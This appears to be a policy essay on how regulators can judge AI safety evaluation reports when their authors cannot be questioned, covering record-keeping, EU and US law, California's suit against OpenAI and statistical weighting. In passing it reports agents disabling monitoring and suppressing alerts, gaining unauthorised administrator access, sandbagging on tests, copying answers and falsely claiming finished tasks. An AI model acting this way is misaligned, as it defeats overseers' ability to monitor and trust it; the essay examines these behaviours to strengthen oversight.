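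The assessor could deposit an encrypted copy and let another organisation hold the key, so that a thief would have to break into both places. A cheaper option is to leave the file with the developer and deposit only its hash. The developer could not change the file unnoticed, but could still lose it or refuse to hand it over. A hash is probably enough for a routine capability test. A full deposit seems worth the risk of theft when a regulator relies on the report to allow the release of a dangerous model.

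Even a good file leaves some questions unanswered. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about specific parts of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. A handover interview could settle such questions before the assessor leaves. A colleague who took no part in the test would try to recalculate the score from the file, ask the assessor for help when stuck, and add the answers to the file. This might take a day or two. It should happen at the end of every evaluation, because an assessor who is suddenly dismissed may have no chance to explain anything. The assessor's answers won't reveal a mistake she wants to hide, but recalculating the score might.

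The report should also name someone who will answer questions if the assessor cannot. A successor who has only read the file would be in much the same position as Greggory Longoni, who testified from another analyst's notes. The colleague who disagreed about run 147 would be a better choice, because she saw the work and has shown she will question it. In a small organisation, she and the assessor may both leave, so their contracts should let them answer technical questions from a regulator or an agreed reviewer after they go. The developer could reasonably require the reviewer to keep the answers confidential.

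## What do AI laws and agreements let a regulator demand?

Even if an assessor leaves a complete file, a regulator needs a legal right to see it. How useful that right is depends on which records must be kept, for how long, who may see them, and whether the regulator may question the assessors or test the system itself. The EU's AI Act covers most of these points. Most American measures cover fewer, and several had not taken effect by December 2026.

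| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Act in force, but main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Documents kept for ten years; outside certification for some systems |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Information requests and tests by the European Commission |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
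| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not in force | Approved certifiers; a register of auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual audits |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | Audits by licensed organisations |
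| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies' own controls |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Annual bias audits of hiring tools |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act treats "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, separately from general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. For high-risk systems, Article 18 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep documents for ten years after the system goes on the market, including the technical documentation, the quality management records, and any decisions by outside certifiers. The technical documentation must contain test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, so a reviewer would at least know whose work she was reading, even if those people had left.

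The logs a system generates while running need to be kept for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. A reviewer investigating a hiring tool three years after its release may therefore find the original test reports but no record of how the tool treated its first applicants. Article 18 also requires each EU country to set rules for keeping the documents available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes.

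National authorities that monitor products on the market, unlike the public, have a right to see the documentation and the data used to train and test the system. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it and other ways of checking the system have not been enough.

A regulator can't use most of this yet, because the Digital Omnibus amended the EU AI Act in July and moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

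### When a certifier closes

Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products. Providers assess many other high-risk systems themselves, so the closure of a notified body would affect only part of the market. General-purpose models do not go through notified bodies.

*Article 36*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a notified body that plans to stop assessing AI systems to give its clients and the authority at least a year's notice. Its certificates may remain valid for nine months after it stops, but only if another notified body confirms in writing that it will take responsibility for the systems. The new body must fully assess each system within those nine months before issuing a new certificate.

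If a notified body closes on 1 March 2029 and another agrees to take over its clients, the old certificates can last until 1 December 2029. If no other body agrees, this rule gives the clients no extra time, even if their systems are safe and nobody doubts the original assessments.

That is stricter than the American approach to Arthur Andersen's clients, who could generally keep using the firm's old reports. The difference seems reasonable, because an audit report on the 2001 accounts covers a year that has ended, while a certificate covers a system that people still use and somebody needs to monitor.

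An authority can also withdraw a notified body's approval for no longer meeting the requirements. Only properly issued certificates can then stay valid for nine months, and only if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another body takes immediate responsibility for the systems and finishes its assessment within 12 months. The national authority can extend the certificates by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

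When a notified body closes or loses its approval, Article 36 of the EU AI Act requires the national authority to make sure that somebody keeps the body's files. The authority must show them on request to market surveillance authorities and to its counterparts in other EU countries. The article doesn't give the new notified body the same right, so although the new body can get the provider's own documents, it may never see the old body's working papers. The article also doesn't require the old body's former staff to answer questions, so the full reassessment has to make up for the missing papers and answers.

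### General-purpose models

For general-purpose models, Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider has complied. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it test the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

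Article 91 applies to the provider. If METR or Apollo Research has tested a model under contract, the Commission can ask the provider for its information about the test, but cannot use the article to summon the outside assessor.

The right to test partly makes up for this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such tests work. The Commission must specify in its decision what access it wants and by when, and may set a minimum speed for the service. Access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the computers that run it, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. The provider may not impose limits that seriously interfere with the evaluation. On paper, this is much wider access than OpenAI's embedded assessors got by contract. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026,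 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission may also order the provider to turn off any logging that would track the test. This makes it harder for a developer to learn the questions and prepare its next model for them. But it also removes a second record of the test, so a reviewer who later suspected that the assessors had lost or discarded some runs could not compare their transcripts with the developer's logs. The Commission should therefore save every run itself whenever it uses this power.

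The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. They must protect the sensitive information they receive and keep it available to the Commission. These duties probably cover data from the developer, but it is less clear that they cover an expert's notes on why she excluded a test run. The regulation sets no retention period for such notes, so the Commission should make keeping them a condition of each expert's appointment.

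Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts she has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify her. But METR, Apollo and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI, so some of the people with the most experience testing these models may find it hard to show they are independent.

If the Commission reaches preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the provider can see every document mentioned in them, with other parties' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file without redactions, but are not allowed to share it with the provider. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply. Customers, insurers and other outside reviewers get no access under these rules. The Commission can also require anyone who redacts a document to describe each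 missing piece, so it knows more about what was removed than readers of most public AI reports do.

The Commission normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each request for documents or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice. Evidence about an old test can therefore matter long after the people who ran it have left.

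### What the EU code adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable models a recognised way to show they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to keep the descriptions and results of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also track the main decisions in their risk assessments, which a reviewer would otherwise have to ask about.

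Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched early and found nobody qualified. Their report to the AI Office includes any reports by these evaluators that confidentiality terms allow them to share, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

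Five samples can show what a test looked like, but they are too few to check the scoring. Even if a reviewer found no errors in the five, the true error rate could be as high as about 45% at 95% confidence. The AI Office would need to exercise its right to request more samples before relying on a close result.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission can still use Articles 91 and 92 against it.

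### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, but it gives the state no routine right to test a model. A developer may redact what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the redacted material for five years. Developers also cannot use contracts to stop employees who work on serious safety risks from reporting catastrophic dangers to the attorney general. This could help an employee who assessed a model and later signed a confidentiality agreement, but it does less for outside assessors because the protection covers employees.

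New York's RAISE Act could have done more for later reviewers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, which is close to the accountants' rule about writing for an experienced auditor. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53. The amended act relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

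Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so nobody has yet written a report under it. The law's value to later reviewers will depend partly on whether auditors must keep their evidence as well as their conclusions. In California, an early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. A register would help a reviewer find out whether an auditor still existed and had received complaints, but it wouldn't preserve the auditor's working papers.

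The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set national requirements for independent audits and incident reports, and these requirements would vary with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsors want uniform standards instead of differing state laws. OpenAI supports the idea of mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

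The bill, introduced in July, would have the government license competing organisations to check developers, and the government could revoke a licence if an organisation's work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026). Fathom is a non-profit that has promoted this model of oversight, so it is not a neutral source. Revoking a licence would raise the same problem as when a notified body closes, because regulators would need the organisation's files to decide which of its earlier reports they could still trust. Congress could solve this in advance by specifying who must keep the files.

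A regulator cannot use the White House Accord of September 2026 to demand a transcript or an interview. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the accord. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "statement of principles" under which the companies voluntarily adopt "robust internal controls". If a company broke these promises, a state could still argue in court that the company had misled the public.

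### California's suit against OpenAI

Lawsuits can uncover evidence that no AI law requires a developer to publish. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. Both claims rely on laws that are not specific to AI.

Months earlier, in early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter doesn't force a company to hand anything over, but a company that deletes its logs after receiving one will have trouble persuading a judge that it did not expect a lawsuit.

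California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further in late September by serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The state can use a subpoena before it has sued anyone, and can ask a court to enforce it if the company refuses.

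During the state's investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The METR and Redwood investigators could not have produced this figure, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only one attack. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these incidents itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The meaning of the figure also depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control, and the state can now ask the company about that.

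Once a suit is under way, each side can use a process called discovery to get evidence from the other. California could use it in several ways:

- **Documents.** It could demand the transcripts, internal messages about the attack, and the six drafts that the METR and Redwood investigators sent to OpenAI.
- **Written questions.** It could ask OpenAI to list the 80 or so incidents and explain how it counted them. The company would have to answer under oath.
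- **Depositions.** It could question people under oath before the trial, including former employees such as Tomek Korbak, who could explain what he knew about the logs. A confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering, although the judge can limit who sees the answers.
- **Inspection.** It could ask to examine or test electronic records in OpenAI's possession, and perhaps the systems that produced them.

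This applies to people as well as documents, unlike Article 91. It could also cover subjects that the Hugging Face investigation left out, such as the complaint's allegation that agents gained administrator access to critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Discovery is slow, though, and companies often dispute what they have to produce. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported California's complaint that OpenAI had not answered the state's "detailed questions". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that every major AI lab has the same problem. No court has ruled on the claims. A judge may also keep sensitive evidence confidential, and if the two sides settle, other reviewers may never see it.

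A court order can't produce records that were never made. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the complaint cites OpenAI's own finding that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did that during one of the incidents, the state may have to rely on whatever other systems recorded.

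### Two reviews of the same companies in New York City

A regulator can miss problems even when it has every document it needs. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 24/30, or 0.8.

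The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller published these results in December 2025.

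The Comptroller blamed the difference on the department's review, in which staff had not used their own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. A reviewer with no fixed list of questions can easily accept a summary that looks complete without checking whether the auditor was independent or the data suitable. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned such matters, as well as the quality of the audits and whether companies had posted them properly.

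One company may account for several of the 17 problems, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. The problems were also only potential violations, and the Comptroller's staff may have been too strict in some cases. Someone would have to investigate each one, perhaps by questioning the auditor or asking for the underlying data.

Both reviews also started from companies that had published an audit, and the department found those companies through work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that used a hiring tool but published no audit would not have been on the list, and there may be many such employers. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit under the law and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although some Fortune 500 companies may not use a tool that the law covers.

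Complaints from job applicants might have revealed some of the missing employers, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to consult the technology office more and, where appropriate, to interview people and watch demonstrations of the tools instead of only reading about them. But it declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, so nobody has established how many were real.

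## How much weight should a report get when its authors cannot be asked?

A regulator that cannot investigate every doubtful report still has to decide how much to rely on each one. Giving a whole report a single verdict is usually a mistake, because it can contain one claim that any expert could check from the transcripts and another that depends almost entirely on the assessor's judgment.

In the invented network-attack report, a reviewer can confirm from one transcript that the model solved a particular task. To check the score of 30%, she needs the whole file, including the dropped tasks and discarded runs. The claim that the model does not give "substantial help" to a skilled attacker is the hardest to check without the assessor, who never defined the term.

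Barrett and colleagues separated claims in this way when they reviewed DeepMind's safety case. They asked whether the evidence for each claim would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, and graded that evidence on a five-level scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. DeepMind's tests moderately confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly confirmed that the model lacked such stealth in real use.

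### Successes are easier to check than failures

If a transcript shows a model breaking into a simulated network, a reviewer can follow the attack step by step, perhaps with an expert's help, without questioning the assessor. Poor instructions or a short deadline would only have made the attack less likely to succeed, so neither is a reason to doubt that it did.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about rare incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A log search will return few candidates, so people can check each one by hand. The evaluator should worry more about incidents the search missed.

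A model may fail a test because it lacked the ability, or because it lacked a tool, time or good instructions. If a claim about a model's capabilities omits how they were elicited, *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats it as a claim about a testing configuration.

The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the computing budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the hacking tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time grew from roughly 2 hours long to 14. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens, so an assessor who had stopped at 10 million could have truthfully reported that every model failed it.

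*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the methods behind these results. In the hacking tests, the model got automatic feedback from the software on whether it had succeeded, and could keep trying. That seems fair for hacking, since real attackers usually know whether they have got in. It would be less realistic for a task where nobody can tell quickly whether the answer is right. Larger budgets also don't always help, since every model stopped improving within the usual budget on a set of medical questions.

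Faulty tasks cause failures too. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test of AI customer service agents and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to suspect the task or the grader before the model when many attempts produce no successes.

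A reviewer with good transcripts can find many of these faults, though it takes skill. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) had the people who wrote the physics tasks reread 168 runs and a second group check their reports. This review found nine runs that the graders had wrongly failed. But transcripts can't show what the model would have done with instructions nobody tried. The assessor knows how hard she looked for better instructions and whether she expected them to help, so being unable to question her matters most when she concludes that a model cannot do something.

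This asymmetry applies to questions about whether a model can do something. Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it can reverse when the question is how often the model does it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of requests, and an assessor wants to know which. In 520 prompts, the higher rate would produce about five harmful answers. Finding none raises the odds in favour of the lower rate about 14-fold. Finding exactly one still raises them about sevenfold, because the higher rate would usually have produced more.

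The clean result is much weaker evidence about rarer harms. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 harmless answers multiply the odds of the lower rate by only 1.3. These figures hold only if the prompts are independent, so a test with many near-copies of the same question provides even less evidence.

### False successes and false records

A success can mislead if the model found the answer instead of working it out. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an audit of runs from 15 agent benchmarks. In one, Frontier Science, 331 of the 494 audited runs had a fault of this general kind, mostly because the agent had found the original scientific paper and copied its solution. Five benchmarks had no such faults among their audited runs.

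If the transcript shows the agent opening the paper, a reviewer can discount the success, but transcripts don't always show this. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in test cases built to give the model the correct solution, the transcripts rarely made it clear that the model had been given it. A reviewer therefore also needs a copy of the files that the model could read. In the network-attack test, that copy would contain the leftover configuration file.

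Falsified records are a more serious problem, because a success is as easy to invent as a failure. Strange details sometimes expose them. FDA Law Blog's *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns* describes an animal study with implausible bleeding assessments and weight gains in pigs.

The reviewer can also check a recorded attack more directly. If the transcript includes every command, she can run them against a copy of the simulated network, even if the model no longer exists. An invented attack will probably fail. If the attack works, she knows it is real, but she still needs the developer's logs or a signed record to show that the model wrote it rather than a person. She has no comparable way to check a report that a model failed to carry out an attack.

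### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how doubt about elicitation affects a conclusion. A regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. The test for that capability clears 95% of harmless models and misses 10% of dangerous ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. The test would clear 20 of the dangerous models and 760 of the harmless ones. The risk that a cleared model is dangerous is therefore:

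20 / (20 + 760) ≈ 2.6%

Now suppose the assessor is gone and the file doesn't describe the elicitation. The regulator sees an even chance that it was weak, in which case the test missed 60% of dangerous models. The average miss rate is then 35%, so the test would clear 70 dangerous models:

70 / (70 + 760) ≈ 8.4%

The same doubt has much less effect on a warning.

| Elicitation | Risk after a clean result | Risk after a positive result |
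|---|---|---|
| Good: misses 10% | 2.6% | 82% |
| Even chance of good or weak | 8.4% | 76% |
| Weak: misses 60% | 13.6% | 67% |

If a reader doesn't know how good the elicitation was, the risk after a clean result more than triples, but the risk after a positive result falls by only six percentage points. The main weakness of a positive result is that the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. A reviewer may be able to rule out that error by reading the flagged model's transcripts.

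Whether the difference between 2.6% and 8.4% matters depends on the stakes. Under a standard rule that Kaur sets out, if releasing a dangerous model would be *L* times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the regulator should allow release only when the odds of danger are no higher than 1 to *L*. A risk of 2.6% means odds of 1 to 38, and 8.4% means about 1 to 11. If the regulator considers a dangerous release 20 times as bad, the rule allows release at the lower figure but not at the higher one. At 5 times, it allows release at both figures, and at 100 times at neither, so in those two cases the regulator would gain little from settling which figure is right.

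The elicitation log and the results of a positive control could settle the question. The log would show whether the score was still rising when the assessor stopped. In a positive control, the assessor runs the same test on models she already knows have the capability.

Suppose the file shows that the test caught all five models in its positive control. A test that misses 10% of such models would do this about 59% of the time (0.9^5), and one that misses 60% would do it only 1% of the time (0.4^5). The risk after a clean result then falls to about 2.8%. If the test caught only two of the five, the elicitation was almost certainly weak, and the risk is about 13%.

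According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even a good reference model can mislead if the new model hides its ability when it recognises a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which testers could not reliably tell whether a model was hiding its ability.

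### The regulator's choices

A regulator can respond to each claim in one of five ways.

| Choice | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept | The file supports the claim and the system has not changed, or little depends on the claim |
| Accept for a limited purpose or time | The claim holds for the tested version and settings, but the decision concerns something wider |
| Seek corroboration | The file has a gap that other evidence could fill |
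| Order re-performance | The decision depends on the claim, the file cannot settle it, and the model or the original outputs still exist |
| Set aside | Somebody falsified the records, or nothing shows how the assessor reached the claim |

Barrett and colleagues judged the stakes by how severe the harm could be, how many situations could expose people to it, and whether anyone could control it once it began. Even when the stakes are high, the regulator may not need to repeat the whole test. Before spending months on a thin report, it can return the report with a list of missing records. Barrett and colleagues thought they could have done this with DeepMind's safety case if they had been in closer contact with the company.

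When the file leaves several doubts, the regulator has to choose which to pursue. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes ranking them by how likely each is to prove correct and how much it would weaken the argument. By that method, the regulator would look into a 30% chance of an error that would reverse the decision before an 80% chance of one that would barely change a score. The four routes that the US nuclear regulator accepts for old data suggest where to look for answers.

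A different team should normally redo the tests, because the original one might repeat its mistake. Lachman Consultants' *Two Chinese Testing Labs Come Under Serious FDA Scrutiny* (2025) reports that the FDA has required companies with questionable studies either to repeat them at a different research organisation or to justify their reliability. For many hacking tests, the computing cost does not justify skipping the repeat. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, all 200 runs of the invented network-attack test would cost around $2,000, though newer models may be more expensive and staff time would cost more.

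Age weakens a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability more than a warning that it has one. If a stored version of a model carried out an attack last year, it presumably still can. A finding that it could not may go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because people find better ways to use it and computing power gets cheaper.

Findings about a company's models in general go out of date even faster. AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would increase eightfold in about 14 months, so a general assurance that old is little evidence about the newest models.

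### Two invented reports

A small evaluator found that a coding agent switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 50 runs. The evaluator closed 14 months ago, but it had deposited its transcripts, settings and server logs with a government institute, and the files still match their recorded hash. The developer has updated the agent twice since then and says it has fixed the problem.

The regulator can accept that the tested version switched off the monitor, because the server logs match the transcripts. The 6% rate is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%. The evaluator concluded that the agent was trying to finish faster, not to avoid being watched. That is an interpretation, so the regulator should ask another expert to read the three transcripts before relying on it.

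None of this shows what the current version does. The regulator should accept the report as grounds for ordering a new test, but not as proof that today's product is unsafe. It should also ask for more than 50 runs. Even if the agent left the monitor on in all 50, the true rate at which it turns the monitor off could be nearly 6%, almost the same as before.

A developer that wants to release a model next month submits a nine-page report, only two months old, which concludes that the model cannot help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The model failed all 40 practical tasks. The assessor has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the developer supplies no transcripts, budget, elicitation log or positive control.

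The regulator might accept that the model scored zero on those tasks with those settings, but it should not conclude that the model lacks the ability, since the tasks may have been faulty or the budget too small. Because the possible harm is severe, the regulator should order a different team to repeat the test before release, with a positive control and several budgets. If the developer produced the transcripts and let the assessor answer questions, repeating part of the test might be enough.

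### Exclusion or reduced weight

A stricter regulator could refuse to consider any report that nobody can explain. This rule is simple to apply and gives assessors a strong reason to keep good files. It also spares officials from having to discount an impressive number after reading it. American criminal courts have similar worries about letting judges decide which untested statements look reliable.

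FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* states that the agency will reject all study data from a testing company called Mid-Link until the company fixes its problems. The FDA decided this after finding that Mid-Link had copied results from another study or submitted false or otherwise invalid data. Its decision is a good reason to exclude reports from an assessor who has falsified some of them, but a much weaker reason to exclude an honest report because its author has changed jobs.

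Excluding a report also discards any warning it contains. In the worked example, a regulator that ignored a positive result would keep its estimate at 20% instead of raising it to 76%. If the developer may release the model unless the regulator objects, an exclusion rule meant to be cautious could allow the release of a dangerous model.

Giving the report less weight seems the better general approach, provided that the regulator can explain the basis for the reduction. If the regulator has no idea whether the test misses 10% of dangerous models or 95%, any discount is a guess. A test that missed 95% of dangerous models and cleared 95% of harmless ones would clear both kinds equally often, so a clean result would leave the risk at 20%. The regulator can therefore admit such a report and still give its clean result no weight.

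### Who gains from silence

If readers always give a report less weight when its author cannot be questioned, a developer benefits when an assessor who wrote a warning cannot speak. The developer could silence her by ending her contract or enforcing a confidentiality agreement. It could also benefit without planning to, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement signed before the test would have the same effect.

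If a report never loses weight because its authors cannot be questioned, assessors have less reason to write down what they did. Documentation takes time, and they often have little. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Kirgis and colleagues see the same problem with reading logs, which takes a lot of work to do well and which evaluators can skip with little consequence to themselves.

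A regulator can reduce both problems by weighting a report mainly by the documentation in its file. A well-documented warning would then keep most of its weight if its author became unavailable, so a developer would gain little by silencing her. Poor documentation would reduce a report's weight even if its author could still be questioned.

When the file leaves a question open, the regulator should find out who is preventing an answer. It could ask the developer to let the assessor answer in confidence. If the developer refuses, the regulator would not discount a warning because the assessor's answers are missing, or assume that those answers would have supported a favourable report. This rule is simpler than forfeiture by wrongdoing, which requires proof of intent.

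This rule could protect a careless assessor who published an alarming claim and then left, so the rule should excuse only missing answers, and missing records should still count against the claim. If the developer holds the records and won't release them, the regulator should treat that as another refusal to answer.

### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision still has to go against someone. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep risks below acceptable levels, and that a lack of clear evidence of danger should not be enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a practical reason for putting the burden on developers: they have much better access to the relevant information and expertise than regulators do.

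*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar argument in international law. When New Zealand tried to continue its *Nuclear Tests* case, Judge Weeramantry reasoned that the burden of proof should shift to the party creating a threat if the threat may be irreversible and that party holds most of the information. He was writing in dissent, so his opinion is not binding.

Medical device makers already have a similar duty. FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024) reminds them that they must vet the laboratories they hire and independently verify the results before submitting them. A company therefore cannot avoid responsibility for the data just by saying that an outside laboratory produced it.

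The main objection is that an AI developer may be unable to prove what the rule demands. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Kaur considers a regulator that starts from even odds between two harm rates and treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a delay. It would need 915 prompts without a harmful answer to conclude that a model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and 92,097 to conclude that it is 0.005% rather than 0.01%. A rule that accepted only test results might therefore block harmless models too, so developers should also be able to rely on safeguards, monitoring and limited access.

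A reasonable rule is that whoever wants to use the report must back up its findings. A developer that cites a clean report to justify a release should have to produce the records or repeat the test. A regulator that cites a warning to justify a fine should have to prove that the warning is correct, and the developer should have a chance to answer it. The regulator should need less proof to order a new test, because making a developer spend some time and money on an unnecessary test is less serious than punishing it for something it didn't do.

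### When somebody else offers an explanation

If the author can't be questioned, readers may get an explanation of her report from a successor, the developer's staff or an AI model. A clear, confident explanation can be more persuasive than incomplete logs, even if it comes from a source that never saw the test.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used a benchmark that records true outcomes separately to study agents that claimed to have finished a task when they had not. Confident wording systematically misled the AI models that judged these runs. The experiment did not test people reading audit reports, but people can also mistake confidence for knowledge.

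A reviewer can protect herself by writing down what the records support before she hears the explanation. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers should ideally decide which parts of a safety case are weakest before seeing the developer's own assessment.

The regulator should then ask what the records would contain if the explanation were true. Suppose an engineer says that a faulty server caused all ten crashes in the network-attack test. The server logs should then show the same fault in all ten runs. If the logs for two runs show that the model's own attack used up the memory, the engineer is wrong about those two, however well he explains the rest. If the logs no longer exist, she can note his explanation but should still treat the cause of the crashes as unknown.
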